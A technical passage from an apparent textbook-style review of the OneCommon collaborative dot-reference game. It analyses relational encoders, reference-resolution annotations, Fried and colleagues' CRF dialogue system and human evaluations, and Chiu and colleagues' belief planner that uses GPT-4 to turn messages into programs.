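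| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | All test examples | One view per game | Won games only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Scene only, simple encoder | 27.9 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Scene only, relational encoder | 31.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| Scene and dialogue, simple encoder | 40.3 | 40.9 | 43.8 |
| Scene and dialogue, relational encoder | 43.1 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| People | not tested | 82.5 | 90.8 |

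The last row gives the average score of two people who read 100 of the games in the middle column, 76 of which the players had won.

A model that read no words predicted the chosen dot about twice as often as chance, so the appropriate baseline for a score of 40 percent on this task is about 30 percent, not 14. Adding the conversation clearly improved accuracy in the first column, by 11 or 12 points (*p* < 10⁻⁹). People with the same information got over 80 percent, so the models still missed much of what the text contains.

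The relational encoder scored higher than the simple one in every column, with and without the conversation, but Udagawa and Aizawa found that its advantage was not statistically significant (*p* > 0.1). Chance could affect the comparison through the starting weights or the choice of test games. Over ten runs, the simple and relational dialogue models averaged 40.3 and 43.1 percent, with standard deviations of about one point, so the starting weights are unlikely to explain the gap, but the choice of test games might. The published percentages in the middle column fit whole numbers of games if that column contains 675, in which case the relational model got 297 right and the simple one 276. A different set of games could easily have shrunk that lead of 21.

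It is also unclear what the relational encoder helped with. In the first column, its lead was larger without the conversation (4.0 points) than with it (2.8), which suggests that comparing pairs helped the model more with finding the dot that stands out than with understanding phrases about relations. In the middle column, its lead was larger with the conversation (3.1 points) than without it (1.5). The data are too noisy to tell which pattern is real.

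By the same arithmetic, the last column contains 534 won games, which leaves 141 lost ones in the middle column. On those 141, the relational model correctly predicted 33 choices with the conversation and 31 without it, and the simple model predicted 42 and 36. So reading the text was of almost no use to either model when the players had misunderstood each other. People did better but not well, with about 56 percent on the 24 lost games in their sample. When a conversation has gone wrong, it may no longer determine what the player clicked. Still, the gap between people's 56 percent and the models' 23 percent (relational) and 30 percent (simple) shows that the text contained useful information the models missed.

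### One vector for each dot

In their 2020 paper Udagawa and Aizawa changed the encoder so that it no longer squeezes the scene into one vector. Each dot keeps a vector of its own, made of two parts joined end to end:

*v*ᵢ = [ *A*(*d*ᵢ) ; Σ *R*(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) ], with the sum running over the six other dots *d*ⱼ.

*A* and *R* are both single layers. *A* takes the dot's own four properties, while *R* takes the dot's differences from one other dot, and the encoder adds up the outputs of *R* for the six other dots. *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* (2021) gives this formula for a closely related model, and the 2020 paper describes the input to *R* as relative attributes, such as distance. Since the differences are in the input, the network no longer has to learn subtraction, and the relations stay attached to the dot they concern.

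In Ruth's window, the vector for dot 3 could record one smaller dot to its lower left (dot 1) and two smaller dots to its upper right (dots 5 and 7). That would fit a dot in the middle of a line, and hardly any other dot in the window would have the same vector. But the encoder can't show that dots 1 and 5 lie in exactly opposite directions from dot 3, because it adds the information about dot 5 to the information about dot 7. It can therefore only approximate relations among three dots.

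The sum may retain even less than this. *R* multiplies the differences by a matrix and applies tanh, which is almost a straight line for small inputs. On the straight part, adding up a dot's differences from the six others gives exactly seven times its difference from the average of the window. For shade, dot 3's differences add up to −3.1, which is seven times the difference between its −0.4 and the average of 0.04. This helps with "the dark one", since it shows whether a dot is dark compared with the rest of the window, but it is of little use for "the one to the left of the big one". Nobody seems to have checked whether the trained network stayed on the straight part of the curve.

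The 2020 model chooses a dot using attention, with one small MLP scoring every dot's vector against the GRU's final hidden state. It predicted 67.8 percent of choices correctly, averaged over ten runs.

### Why the jump is not a measure of relations

Going from 43.1 percent to 67.8 in a year looks like a triumph for the better relational encoder. But several things changed at once.

The 2020 experiments used easier games, including only those that the players had won, and corrected obvious misspellings. The 2019 relational model scored 49.4 percent on won games, so a fair comparison puts the gap at about 18 points, not 25. The 2020 models also had the advantage of training only on won games, so they did not learn to imitate confused players.

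The attention step is probably more important. The 2019 classifier had a separate output for each of the seven places in the list, so it had to learn what "the small black one" looks like in each place. The 2020 model scores every dot with the same weights, so what it learns from dot 2 in one game applies to dot 6 in the next. This is Santoro and colleagues' argument for sharing *g*, applied to single dots. Sharing weights would help even without the relational half of each vector.

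Udagawa and Aizawa did not report results with that half removed, which would have settled the matter. The closest test is of the 2021 model, which plays a version of the game with moving dots and uses the same kind of spatial encoder. It correctly predicted 76.4 percent of the first choices in each game. This fell to 56.3 percent without information about shade and 58.4 percent without size, but only to 74.4 percent without location. Removing location removes both a dot's own position and its position relative to every other dot, so this encoder was getting very little from "above", "left" or "in a line", although players use such words constantly. Udagawa and colleagues found a similar weakness when they checked the 2020 encoder against individual phrases about placement.

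Fried and colleagues kept the 2020 encoder but raised the score on the final choice to 83.3 percent, mainly by adding a memory of which dots the players had mentioned. When they rebuilt the older model for comparison, they also replaced tanh with a different activation function and used standard starting weights. The rebuilt model won 50.7 percent of its hardest games against a copy of itself, compared with 45.8 percent for the original. Since these routine programming choices made a difference of about 5 points, a 3-point difference between two encoders in models this rough is weak evidence that one encoder is better.

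### How current models relate objects

Both encoders are now mainly of historical interest. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) treats the Relation Network as a 2017 method and says it extracts only superficial relationships. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models and vision-language models, have replaced it and are its fairly direct descendants. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes a Relation Network as attention in which every pair has a fixed weight of 1, and proposes letting the network learn the weights instead.

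A transformer learns these relations by using attention among all the items in its input, which adds information about the other items to each item's vector. The items can be words as well as parts of a scene, so the conversation can influence which objects get compared. After "three in a line", the vector for dot 3 could draw mostly on dots 1 and 5 and ignore the other four, which a plain sum cannot do. Transformers also repeat this step many times. Once dot 5's vector contains information about dot 1, comparing dot 3 with dot 5 involves three dots, so the model can learn the relation that the 2019 model lost in its sum. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* had proposed a similar remedy, in which one summed vector per object feeds a second round of comparisons.

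What a transformer can learn from such comparisons still depends on its input. Vision-language models usually receive a picture cut into small patches rather than a list of objects with their coordinates, so they have to find the seven dots before they can relate them. Udagawa and Aizawa's models did not need this step because their input already described the dots in 28 numbers.

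## Testing whether a model knows which dots a phrase refers to

A model can predict a player's final click without following most of the conversation. If it picks the right dot after the message "let's choose the larger one", it may have worked out which pair of dots the players were discussing, or it may have picked a very dark dot, as players often do. Its target selection score is the same either way. To separate the two cases, Udagawa and Aizawa had people mark the dots that each phrase referred to, then tested whether a model could find the same dots. This task is called reference resolution.

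### Marking 40,172 phrases

Trained annotators went through the 5,191 games that players had won and marked every phrase that referred to dots under discussion, 40,172 in all. They left out whatever followed the noun, so "a large dot that's under a small one" contains two phrases, "a large dot" and "a small one".

The answer was obvious for 5,831 phrases because they referred to none or all of the speaker's dots or pointed back to another phrase in the same message. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the other 34,341 by looking at the speaker's window and ticking the dots they thought the speaker meant. At least three workers judged each of these phrases, giving 103,894 judgements. Workers could also mark a phrase as ambiguous, and did so in under 5 percent of judgements.

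Two workers who judged the same phrase gave the same verdict on 96.3 percent of the dots. They chose exactly the same set of dots for 86.9 percent of the phrases, a measure called exact match. Exact match was about 90 percent when a worker had ticked one dot and about 82 percent when the worker had ticked two. Workers agreed slightly more on phrases containing "black" than on those containing "it". Some of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the phrases. For example, one player asked about a medium-sized light grey dot with a darker one below it and to the right, and the workers could reasonably pick different dots.

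The marks reveal misunderstandings that the text alone does not show. In the game with the three smaller circles, the partner's "I think I see it" reads like ordinary acceptance. But both windows show parts of the same board, so anyone can compare the dots marked for "three smaller circles" with those marked for "it" and see that they differ. The annotators linked pronouns to earlier phrases only within a message because "it" in a reply may refer to different dots.

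The 1,569 lost games have no annotations, so the annotated misunderstandings are ones that the players repaired or that did not make them lose. Training on the annotated games therefore gives a model few examples of conversations like Ruth and Omar's.

### One attention module, three outputs

The model that Udagawa and Aizawa trained on these marks uses the 2020 encoder and the GRU described in the previous section. A small MLP, the attention module, scores each dot's vector against a hidden state of the GRU. Three outputs use this module:

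- **The final choice.** The module uses the hidden state after the last word, and the model picks the dot with the highest score.
- **The referents of a phrase.** Here the module uses the average of the hidden states at the first word of the phrase, at its last word and at the end of the message. The end of the message matters because the annotators cut "that's under a small one" off the phrase. The model turns each score into a separate probability, so it gives seven independent yes-or-no answers.
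- **The next word.** The module uses the current hidden state, and its scores decide how much each dot influences the next word. This output lets the model write messages and play whole games.

An error in any of the three outputs adjusts the module they share. There was good reason to expect the marks to help the other two outputs, because a game has about eight marked phrases but only two final clicks, so the marks give the network far more practice at linking words to dots.

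| Percent correct | Final choice | Referents, per dot | Referents, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on referents only | – | 85.8 | 33.9 |
| Trained on choices and words | 67.0 | – | – |
| Trained on all three | 69.1 | 85.9 | 33.7 |
| People | 90.8 | 96.3 | 86.9 |

Reference training raised the score on the final choice by two points, averaged over ten runs, but the joint model resolved references no better than one trained on references alone. The gap between the model and people in the last column is probably larger than it looks, because the 86.9 percent comes from comparing individual workers with each other, while the model was scored against the majority verdict, which is less erratic.

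### Why 86 percent per dot is a weak score

The same model scores nearly as well as people in one of the last two columns and far worse in the other. The per-dot score is the misleading one, because most dots are irrelevant to most phrases. About 70 percent of the phrases refer to a single dot, and for those, a program that always answered "no dots" would get six of the seven dots right.

Udagawa and Aizawa don't report how a program that always answers "no" would do on the whole test set, but we can calculate it from their counts. The average test set has 2,782.5 phrases that refer to one dot, 587.9 that refer to two, 283.3 that refer to three, and so on up to 22.3 that refer to all seven, plus 148.5 that refer to none. These 3,981.5 phrases require about 27,870 yes-or-no answers, one per dot for each phrase. Multiplying each count by its number of dots and adding the results shows that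 the correct answer is "yes" about 5,711 times. The remaining 22,159 are "no", so the program would score 79.5 percent.

The model labeled 85.9 percent of dots correctly, only six points more than the empty answer's 79.5 percent. It removed less than a third of the empty answer's errors, while people remove about four-fifths. On exact match, the empty answer would score under 4 percent.

| Dots the phrase refers to | Always "no dots", per dot | Model, per dot | Model, exact match | People, exact match |
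|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85.7 | 89.3 | 36.9 | 90.3 |
| Two | 71.4 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 82.2 |
| Three | 57.1 | 70.6 | 13.6 | 83.0 |

The model did well on phrases that refer to no dots, with an exact match of 83.5 percent. These phrases are easy to recognize because players use stock wording like "none of them".

The table also shows that, on phrases for one dot, the model got an average of 0.75 dots wrong per phrase and failed on 63 percent of the phrases. A failure therefore involved about 1.2 wrong dots on average, so at least four in five failures must have involved only one. In those failures, the model marked either nothing or the right dot plus one extra. Marking the wrong dot instead of the right one would have counted as two errors, one dot wrongly included and one missed.

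In most cases the model probably marked no dots. Suppose the phrase is "the small grey one" and the model gives three dots probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. None of them reaches one half, so the model answers "no" for all seven dots and makes one error. If it marked its best guess instead, it would make no errors 45 percent of the time and two errors the rest of the time, or 1.1 on average. An unsure model therefore scores better on the per-dot measure by marking nothing, although that answer is certain to be wrong.

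### Counting the dots first

Later in 2020 Udagawa and colleagues trained an extra module to predict from the words how many dots a phrase refers to, from zero to seven, and it was right 92 percent of the time. If it predicts two, the model marks the two dots with the highest scores, however low those scores are. Exact match rose from 33.2 to 54.9 percent, while the per-dot score rose only from 85.7 to 86.0. Much of the original model's failure thus came from not giving an answer. Fried and colleagues later reached 78.2 percent exact match with a model that scores groups of dots together.

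The 2020 model still got nearly half the phrases wrong, and Udagawa and colleagues wanted to know which words caused the errors. In 600 of the games, they marked 4,300 expressions for relations, such as "to the left of" and "darker than", along with the phrases that each one connects. They then sorted the expressions under 24 basic relations and wrote a small test for each relation. The test for "left", for example, checks whether the dots that the model marked for the first phrase lie, on average, further left than those it marked for the second. The dots that people marked passed about 96 percent of the tests, and those that the counting model marked passed 70 percent.

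A model can pass such a test by luck, since one of any two dots has to be further left. The researchers therefore compared the model with versions trained without the relevant property. For "left", the comparison model was trained without the dots' positions.

| Type of relation | Tests | Model | Model without that property | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (left, above) | 1,971 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 95.5 |
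| Proximity (near, alone) | 409 | 74.8 | 61.6 | 94.4 |
| Region (in the middle) | 197 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 97.0 |
| Shade (lighter, darkest) | 472 | 74.8 | 49.2 | 94.1 |
| Size (smaller, largest) | 679 | 78.2 | 54.3 | 97.6 |

Giving the model the dots' positions made almost no difference to how often it got "left" or "above" right. It used positions for "near", passing 77 percent of the tests with them and 56 percent without. It clearly used shade and size, too. So it could often find "the small black one", but was of little use when a player distinguished two similar dots by saying that one was above the other. This is a serious weakness because the players' windows have different centres, so they have to rely on relative positions.

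A model can pass some tests of shade and size without comparing dots. For example, it can satisfy "darker than the one beside it" by marking a very dark dot and ignoring the second phrase, "the one beside it". In 1,805 of the tests, the right dots would have satisfied the relation even without the second phrase, and the model passed 70 percent of these. It passed 65 percent of the 796 tests where the second phrase mattered. The small gap suggests that it was making some comparisons.

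The model was also less sensitive than people to words of degree. When players used "slightly" or similar words about shade, the dots the model marked differed in shade by 38, compared with 29 for the dots players meant. In the 15 cases with strong words such as "much", the differences were 66 for the model and 92 for players. The model marked dots about 80 units apart for both "slightly to the left" and "to the left", while the dots players meant were 54 and 74 units apart, respectively. More recent systems don't have to learn such words from examples. In a system that Chiu and colleagues built in 2023, a language model translates each message into a short program that checks the dots' coordinates directly.

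### Right for the wrong reason

The joint model chose the right dot in 69 percent of cases but found exactly the right dots for only a third of the phrases. Udagawa and Aizawa found a correlation of only 0.23 between the model's average accuracy on the phrases in a game and whether it got the final choice right. They also looked at individual games and concluded that the model was often "correct for the target selection task based on the *wrong reason*", meaning that it picked the same dot as the player without having tracked the dots the players discussed before the choice.

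The conclusion is plausible, since models that read no words predict about 30 percent of the choices, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the averaged accuracy was per-dot, it hardly distinguishes a model that found the right dot from one that marked nothing. Players also discuss dots that turn out not to matter, and a model can lose track of those and still recognise the last one. The two outputs also work differently, since a model always chooses a dot at the end but may mark none when resolving a reference. Some of the gap between 69 and 34 percent must come from that difference, as the counting module showed.

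The same doubt applies to a stranger finding, that the model often could not identify which dots its own phrases referred to. In one game between two copies, the first writes that it has a large black dot with a smaller dark dot to the right. The second replies that it sees that and proposes "the large black dot", but its own reference output marks no dots for that phrase. Perhaps several dots had middling probabilities. Or the network may have produced the sentence because players in the corpus often write such sentences, with little influence from the dots in view.

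Games with people point to the second explanation. Fried and colleagues rebuilt the model and had people play with it. They report that its messages mostly followed one pattern, a dot of some size and shade next to another such dot, and often did not match what was in its window. In one game, a person wrote that they had a dark grey dot "on the line between 7 and 8 o'clock", and the model answered "yes". The person suggested picking that one, and the model answered "ok". They then clicked on different dots, although the transcript reads like short, efficient grounding.

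Two copies of the same model can do more of this without losing than a model and a person can. The table compares how often the copies won with how often players would win by silently clicking on the darkest dot in view.

| Percentage of games won | 4 shared dots | 5 shared dots | 6 shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silently click the darkest dot | 40 | 56 | 75 |
| Two copies, without reference training | 42.1 | 57.4 | 77.0 |
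| Two copies, with reference training | 45.8 | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| Pairs of people | 65.8 | 77.0 | 87.0 |

The copies scored about two points higher than players who never type, and the marks increased that lead to between five and six points. The gain of three to five points from reference training is real, as it was measured over 1,000 games at each level in each of ten runs, but it closes only a small part of the gap to people. The scores don't show that the copies were following anything like the silent rule. But the copies learned from the same games and have identical weights, so they will tend to favour the same dots, and that alone could win many games. *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* notes that a model that succeeds in self-play may be able to coordinate only with itself.

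Even much larger models can answer correctly while citing the wrong evidence. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) used pictures that split into transparent layers, one for the background and one for each object. They asked vision-language models 300 questions and had them name the layers that supported each answer. As the questions required more layers, the models' accuracy at naming the right layers fell much faster than their accuracy at answering. The researchers add that the layers a model names may not be the ones it actually relied on.

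## A dialogue model built around references

Udagawa and Aizawa used the marked phrases only to train their model. During play, the model wrote its messages and chose its dot without working out which dots the partner's phrases referred to. Fried and colleagues built a system in 2021 that handles references explicitly. In every turn, it must work out which dots the partner means before it replies, and choose which dots to talk about before it writes its message. It was the best OneCommon player until the planning system of Chiu and colleagues beat it in 2023.

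### One turn, step by step

If the partner asks whether the system can see "a large black dot to the left of the three grey dots", an example from the paper, the system goes through six steps.

1. It finds the referring expressions. A tagger that Udagawa and Aizawa had trained labels the words, with 98.9 percent accuracy, and here returns "a large black dot" and "the three grey dots".
2. It resolves them. For each phrase, the system picks a set of dots from its own window, which may be empty.
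3. It updates its memory. Each of the seven dots has a separate vector of 64 numbers, and a small recurrent network revises the vector after every message, according to whether the dot was in any of the sets just picked. He and colleagues' player for MutualFriends, which kept a vector for each friend, inspired this design.
4. It decides whether to confirm. A variable takes the value "yes" if every phrase matched at least one dot, "no" if some phrase matched none, and "not applicable" if the partner's message contained no referring expression.
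5. It chooses what to mention. A separate module predicts one or more sets of dots for the reply, in this case the black dot alone.
6. It writes the reply. Another recurrent network produces the words from the chosen sets, the confirmation value and the conversation so far: "Yes, I see that. Let's select the black one."

The system ends the game when this last network produces a "select" marker instead of a message. It then scores each dot using the conversation and the dot's memory vector, and clicks the dot with the highest score.

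The fourth step resembles the acknowledgement in Clark and Schaefer's ranking and has the same weakness, because a "yes" means only that something in the system's window fits. When Ruth types that she has one dark dot, a system in Omar's place would find a dark dot, set the variable to "yes" and agree. It also sets "yes" if the partner describes three dots and it can find only two of them, where a person might answer "I have two of those".

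### Scoring whole sets of dots

The second step uses a conditional random field, a model that scores complete answers instead of separate pieces of an answer. If a message contains *n* phrases, an answer is a list of *n* sets of dots, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. The field gives each list a probability:

P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) ∝ exp( Σ *f*(*r*ₖ) + Σ *ψ*(*r*ₖ) + Σ *ω*(*r*ₖ, *r*ₖ₊₁) )

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The system raises *e* to the power of each list's total score and divides by the sum of these values over all lists, just as attention turns scores into shares. All three kinds of score also depend on the words, though the formula doesn't show this.

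- *f* scores single dots. For each dot in the set, a small MLP compares the phrase with the dot's properties and its memory vector, so "black" can favour dark dots and "it" can favour a dot that somebody has just mentioned.
- *ψ* scores the set as a configuration. For each of the 21 pairs of dots in the window, an MLP reads the phrase and the difference between the two dots, and gives one score for both dots being in the set, another for neither, and a third for only one of them. A further score depends on the number of dots in the set and their average properties, so "three" can favour sets of three.
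- *ω* scores the transition from one phrase to the next. It compares the dots in one set with the dots in the following set, which is how the system can use "to the left of". If the window holds two large black dots, this score can favour the one to the left of the grey ones.

Seven dots make 128 possible sets, so a message with three phrases has over two million possible answers. The system doesn't need to list them all because *ω* links only neighbouring phrases. It can work along the chain with one table of 128 × 128 scores for each link, or 32,768 scores for three phrases.

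The window from the third section shows why it helps to score whole sets. Ruth had dots 1, 3 and 5 in a perfectly straight line, but people also use "line" for dots that are nearly in line, and two other trios come close. The path through dots 4, 5 and 6 bends by about 15 degrees, and the path through 4, 3 and 2 by about 25. Suppose a model has read "three in a line" and gives the three trios probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, numbers invented for this example.

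| Dot | Trios that contain it | Probability that the phrase includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1-3-5 and 4-3-2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1-3-5 and 4-5-6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4-5-6 and 4-3-2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1-3-5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4-3-2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4-5-6 | 0.3 |
| 7 | none | 0 |

A model that decides yes or no for each dot separately selects 3, 4 and 5, which form a triangle. All seven of its probabilities are correct, but nobody could have meant that set. Predicting the number of dots first, as Udagawa and colleagues did, doesn't help here, because 3, 4 and 5 also have the three highest probabilities. The random field compares whole sets of three dots and picks 1, 3 and 5.

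The field does not directly test whether three dots form a straight line, since *ψ* works mostly on pairs. Pairs are enough when a player says "three in a line going up and to the right", because every pair should differ in that direction. If the player gives no direction, the system has to rely on less direct evidence, such as how close together the dots are.

### Choosing a message with a built-in listener

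A true description may still fail to identify a dot. Fried and colleagues deal with this by running the resolver on the system's own draft messages. The idea comes from the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In that framework, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. Its usual applications fix the thing to describe and choose only the description, whereas this system chooses both. For a set of dots *r* and a message *u*, it maximizes

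L(*r*, *u*) = P_mention(*r*)^*a* × P_words(*u* given *r*)^*b* × P_listener(*r* given *u*)^*c*

The first probability comes from the module that predicts what to mention, the second from the network that writes, and the third from the resolver. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* weight the three probabilities.

Take the question about the large black dot again, and suppose the system is considering two replies. The numbers are invented.

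| | "Let's select the grey one" | "Let's select the black one" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of mentioning this dot | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability of these words for it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the listener finds it from the words | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score with all weights equal to 1 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Score with Fried and colleagues' weights | 0.300 | 0.898 |

The grey reply is the more usual thing to say, and with equal weights it scores slightly higher. But there are three grey dots, so a listener would have to guess which one was meant. Fried and colleagues set the weights to 0 for the mention probability, 0.001 for the words and 0.999 for the listener. The score is then almost exactly the listener's probability, and the black reply scores much higher.

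The other two modules supply the candidates. The system starts with the set of dots that the mention module finds most probable and samples 100 messages about it. If the best message scores at least 0.8, the system sends it. Otherwise it moves on to the next set, up to a limit of 20 sets. In the example, it would try the grey dot first, score at most 0.3 (assuming no other wording does better), and send a message about the black dot instead. Other thresholds, including one that restricts the search to the first set, changed success in self-play by only about two points.

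### The listener looks at the wrong window

The listener's probability comes from a resolver that sees the system's own window, so, as Fried and colleagues acknowledge, it only approximates the chance that the partner will find the dot. They suggest that future systems might infer the partner's view and use that instead.

In the earlier example with Ruth's and Omar's different shades, Omar cannot see Ruth's darkest dot. A system in Ruth's place would test "the dark one" on its own window, where the phrase fits that dot very well, and might give the phrase a listener score of 0.95, but Omar would pick a different dot. The objective rewards dots that are easy to single out, and it does not account for the fact that a dot that stands out in one window may not exist in the other.

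The system may still learn something about shared dots indirectly. It was trained only on games that players won, so the mention module may have learned that players prefer dots in certain places, or dots that the partner has already talked about. But that module's probability has a weight of zero, so it affects only the order in which the system tries the candidates.

Results from other tasks suggest that the different windows reduce the benefit. In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication*, Fried (2021) applied the same idea to written instructions, such as how to walk through a simulated building. People followed the instructions correctly 12 to 46 percentage points more often when the program had tested its drafts on a model of the reader. In OneCommon, the corresponding gain was about four points with four shared dots, and Fried and colleagues measured it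 only between copies of the system. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the different windows can't be the whole explanation.

### What each part contributes

Fried and colleagues trained ten copies of each version of the system, using a different split of the 5,191 won games for each copy. They first removed the memory, then also the scores for configurations and transitions, leaving a model that judges each dot separately. The table also includes their rebuilt version of Udagawa and Aizawa's joint model.

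| Percent | Exact match on phrases | Final choice | Next dots to mention, exact match | Games won with a copy, 4 shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier joint model, rebuilt | 35.0 | 69.3 | – | 50.7 |
| No memory, single-dot scores only | 44.3 | 71.6 | 4.8 | 42.3 |
| No memory, all three scores | 76.2 | 70.9 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| Full model | 78.2 | 83.3 | 31.1 | 58.5 |
| Full model with built-in listener | – | – | – | 62.4 |
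| People | 86.9 | 90.8 | – | 65.8 |

Scoring sets of dots raised exact match by 32 points, far more than any change of encoder in the earlier models. The encoder is the one from 2020, so it doesn't explain the gain. The field changed two things at once. It chooses all the dots for a phrase jointly, and it computes each pair score from the phrase and both dots together, whereas the 2020 encoder sums the differences between dots before any words enter the computation. The ablation removes both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

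The gain must extend to phrases that refer to several dots, because only about 70 percent of the phrases refer to one dot. Even if the full model matched the roughly 90 percent agreement between people on one-dot phrases, it would need to get half of the remaining phrases exactly right to reach 78.2 percent overall. By the same calculation, the joint model of Udagawa and Aizawa would have gotten about a quarter of them right.

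The 78.2 percent figure is for phrases written by the player whose window the model sees. In a real game, the system has to interpret phrases from a partner who is looking at a different window, and its exact match on those phrases was 67.0 percent.

Better reference resolution did not improve the final choice until the memory was added. With all three scores but no memory, the system found the right dots for 76.2 percent of the phrases, yet predicted the final click no better than before (70.9 percent against 71.6). Without the memory, the resolver's answers never reach the module that makes the choice. Adding the memory raised accuracy on the final click to 83.3 percent. This suggests that the full model more often chooses a dot because the players discussed it, which was in doubt for the 2020 model. Fried and colleagues did not test the memory without the set scores, so we don't know whether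 it would help if it recorded less accurate references.

The second row of the table shows the risk of splitting a turn into steps. That version was better than the older model at resolving phrases and predicting the final choice, but it won only 42.3 percent of its games, eight points fewer than the older model. The step that decides what to mention probably caused the drop. It picked the same dots as the human player only 4.8 percent of the time, and the writing network then had to describe whatever it had picked. Even a good player would not score close to 100 percent on this measure, since several dots are usually worth mentioning. The older model did not choose a set of dots before writing, so it could not make this mistake.

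The built-in listener brought the system to 62.4 percent with four shared dots, close to the coached players' 65.8 percent. With six shared dots, two copies of the system won 90.9 percent of games, compared with 87.0 percent for people.

### Playing with people

Fried and colleagues were the first to have people play OneCommon with a computer. They chose 100 boards with four shared dots, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each at random with the new system, the earlier joint model or another worker. Workers went through a tutorial, then earned 30 cents per game and 15 more for a win. The study produced 718 complete games. Fried's dissertation gives the exact percentages.

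| Percentage of games won, 4 shared dots | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier joint model, rebuilt | 50.7 | 30.6 |
| Full model with built-in listener | 62.4 | 46.0 |
| Pairs of people in the same study | – | 45.0 |

The new system won one and a half times as many games as the earlier one, a statistically significant difference. Both won less often with people than with copies of themselves, by 16 percentage points for the new system and 20 for the earlier one. The earlier system won 30.6 percent of its games, below the 40 percent that two players could win by silently clicking the darkest dot they see.

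Some of this gap comes from habits that two copies share, such as using "medium" for the same range of sizes or misreading a phrase in the same way. The built-in listener adds to the advantage because the system tunes its messages to the same resolver that its partner uses to interpret them in self-play, apart from the difference in windows. The 2022 survey by Fried and colleagues recommends testing a system with a partner model unlike itself, and with people whenever possible.

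For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the four-point gain from the built-in listener would hold with a human partner. The study with people tested only the complete system, not a version without the listener.

If the games were divided evenly, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the system's 46.0 percent is indistinguishable from the 45.0 percent for pairs of people. But these pairs had no coaching, and the coached players did much better, at 65.8 percent. The result also depends on who plays. When Chiu and colleagues tested the same system two years later with 19 workers and higher pay, it won 55.6 percent of 117 games.

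### Does it keep up with good players?

Fried and colleagues examined this by ranking workers by their success in all games, whoever the partner was, then dropping the weakest step by step and recalculating the results. The new system stayed ahead of the earlier one until the only workers left were those who had won every game. The lead was statistically significant up to the 68th percentile.

They then ranked workers only by how often they won with other people. Workers who did well with people did substantially worse with the new system, and worse still with the earlier one. In their own study, Chiu and colleagues similarly found that the system's success hardly changed as the human players got better. A good partner asks useful questions and describes dots precisely, but this system evidently could not take much advantage of that.

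The second ranking probably exaggerates the gap. Workers who played only a few games with other people may have won them all by luck, so ranking workers on those games selects for luck as well as skill. This raises the score for pairs of people but not the scores for games with a computer. The flat result in Chiu and colleagues' study is less open to this objection, because luck in one set of games would not stop skill from showing in another.

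The transcripts suggest what skilled players do that the system doesn't. In one game, the system writes that it has two large light grey dots with a smaller, darker one below and to the right. The person answers "I have one large lightest grey dot in my entire view". A careful player would infer that one of the two large dots is probably outside the partner's window, but the system just repeats that it has two large light grey dots. Its memory tracks which dots have come up, but not whether the partner can see them. The person does most of the grounding in this exchange, first mentioning a smaller dot beside the large one and then, when the system proposes "the light one", checking that it means the large one.

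People also do several things in one message. In a game between two workers, one asks "is one on top of the other? if so pick the top one". The writer shows that they have found a pair like the one their partner described, gives a detail the partner can check, and says which dot to pick if the detail matches. Fried and colleagues' system picks each message for how easily a listener could find the dots it describes. To write a message like the worker's, the system would have to work out what the partner might answer and what to do in each case. Fried and colleagues propose planning over several turns and reasoning explicitly about uncertainty as next steps.

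## Tracking what the partner can see and choosing informative questions

The 2021 system tested its draft messages on its own window, which is the wrong test when the partner sees different dots. One of its games with people went almost the same way as Ruth and Omar's. The system wrote that it had "one large black dot by itself", the person replied that they had it too, and the two clicked on different dots. *Modeling Perspective-Dependent Ambiguity in Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2022), by Chiu, Zhao and colleagues, uses this game to illustrate the egocentric heuristic, a habit of interpreting phrases only from one's own view that psychologists have also found in people. They built a planner that estimates which of its own dots the partner can see and asks questions to improve the estimate. In 2023, Chiu and colleagues combined a similar planner with a language model that interprets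 the partner's messages, so that the system could play with people.

### A probability for every set of dots

Each of the seven dots in the planner's window is either shared or not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of shared dots. The planner keeps a probability for each set. This list of probabilities, called a belief, estimates the potential common ground. In OneCommon, the players always share four, five or six dots, so only 63 of the 128 sets are allowed, and 35 of those have exactly four dots.

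The 2022 planner began each game with equal probabilities. The 2023 version began with a prior designed to favour sets that keep neighbouring dots together, because the two windows overlap in a single region.

On each turn, the system works out which dots the partner's message is about, updates the 128 probabilities, and then either asks another question or proposes a dot.

### Turning a message into a program

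For the first step, Chiu and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 supplies the conditions for a short Python program, which finds the dots that satisfy them.

Suppose the system has Ruth's window from the target selection example, where dots 1, 3 and 5 form a line. It has asked about the line, and the partner answers, "Yes, is there a small dark one above them?" GPT-4 first classifies the message as a new line of questioning, a follow-up or the end of the game. Here it is a follow-up, so GPT-4 identifies the earlier message that "them" refers to. It then writes separate conditions requiring the new dot to be small, dark and above the earlier dots. A template turns these conditions into a complete program, which takes the stored set of dots 1, 3 and 5 and tries adding each of the other four dots.

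Chiu and colleagues wrote the functions that test the conditions by hand. For example, a dot counts as small if its size is below −0.3. Dots 4 and 7 are small, with sizes of −0.6 and −0.4. Both are above the line, but only dot 7 is dark. So the system can answer "yes", and it has evidence that the partner sees dots 1, 3, 5 and 7.

This approach handles relations such as "left" and "above" far more reliably than the 2020 model did, because a program only has to compare two coordinates. The remaining risk is that GPT-4 mistranslates the message.

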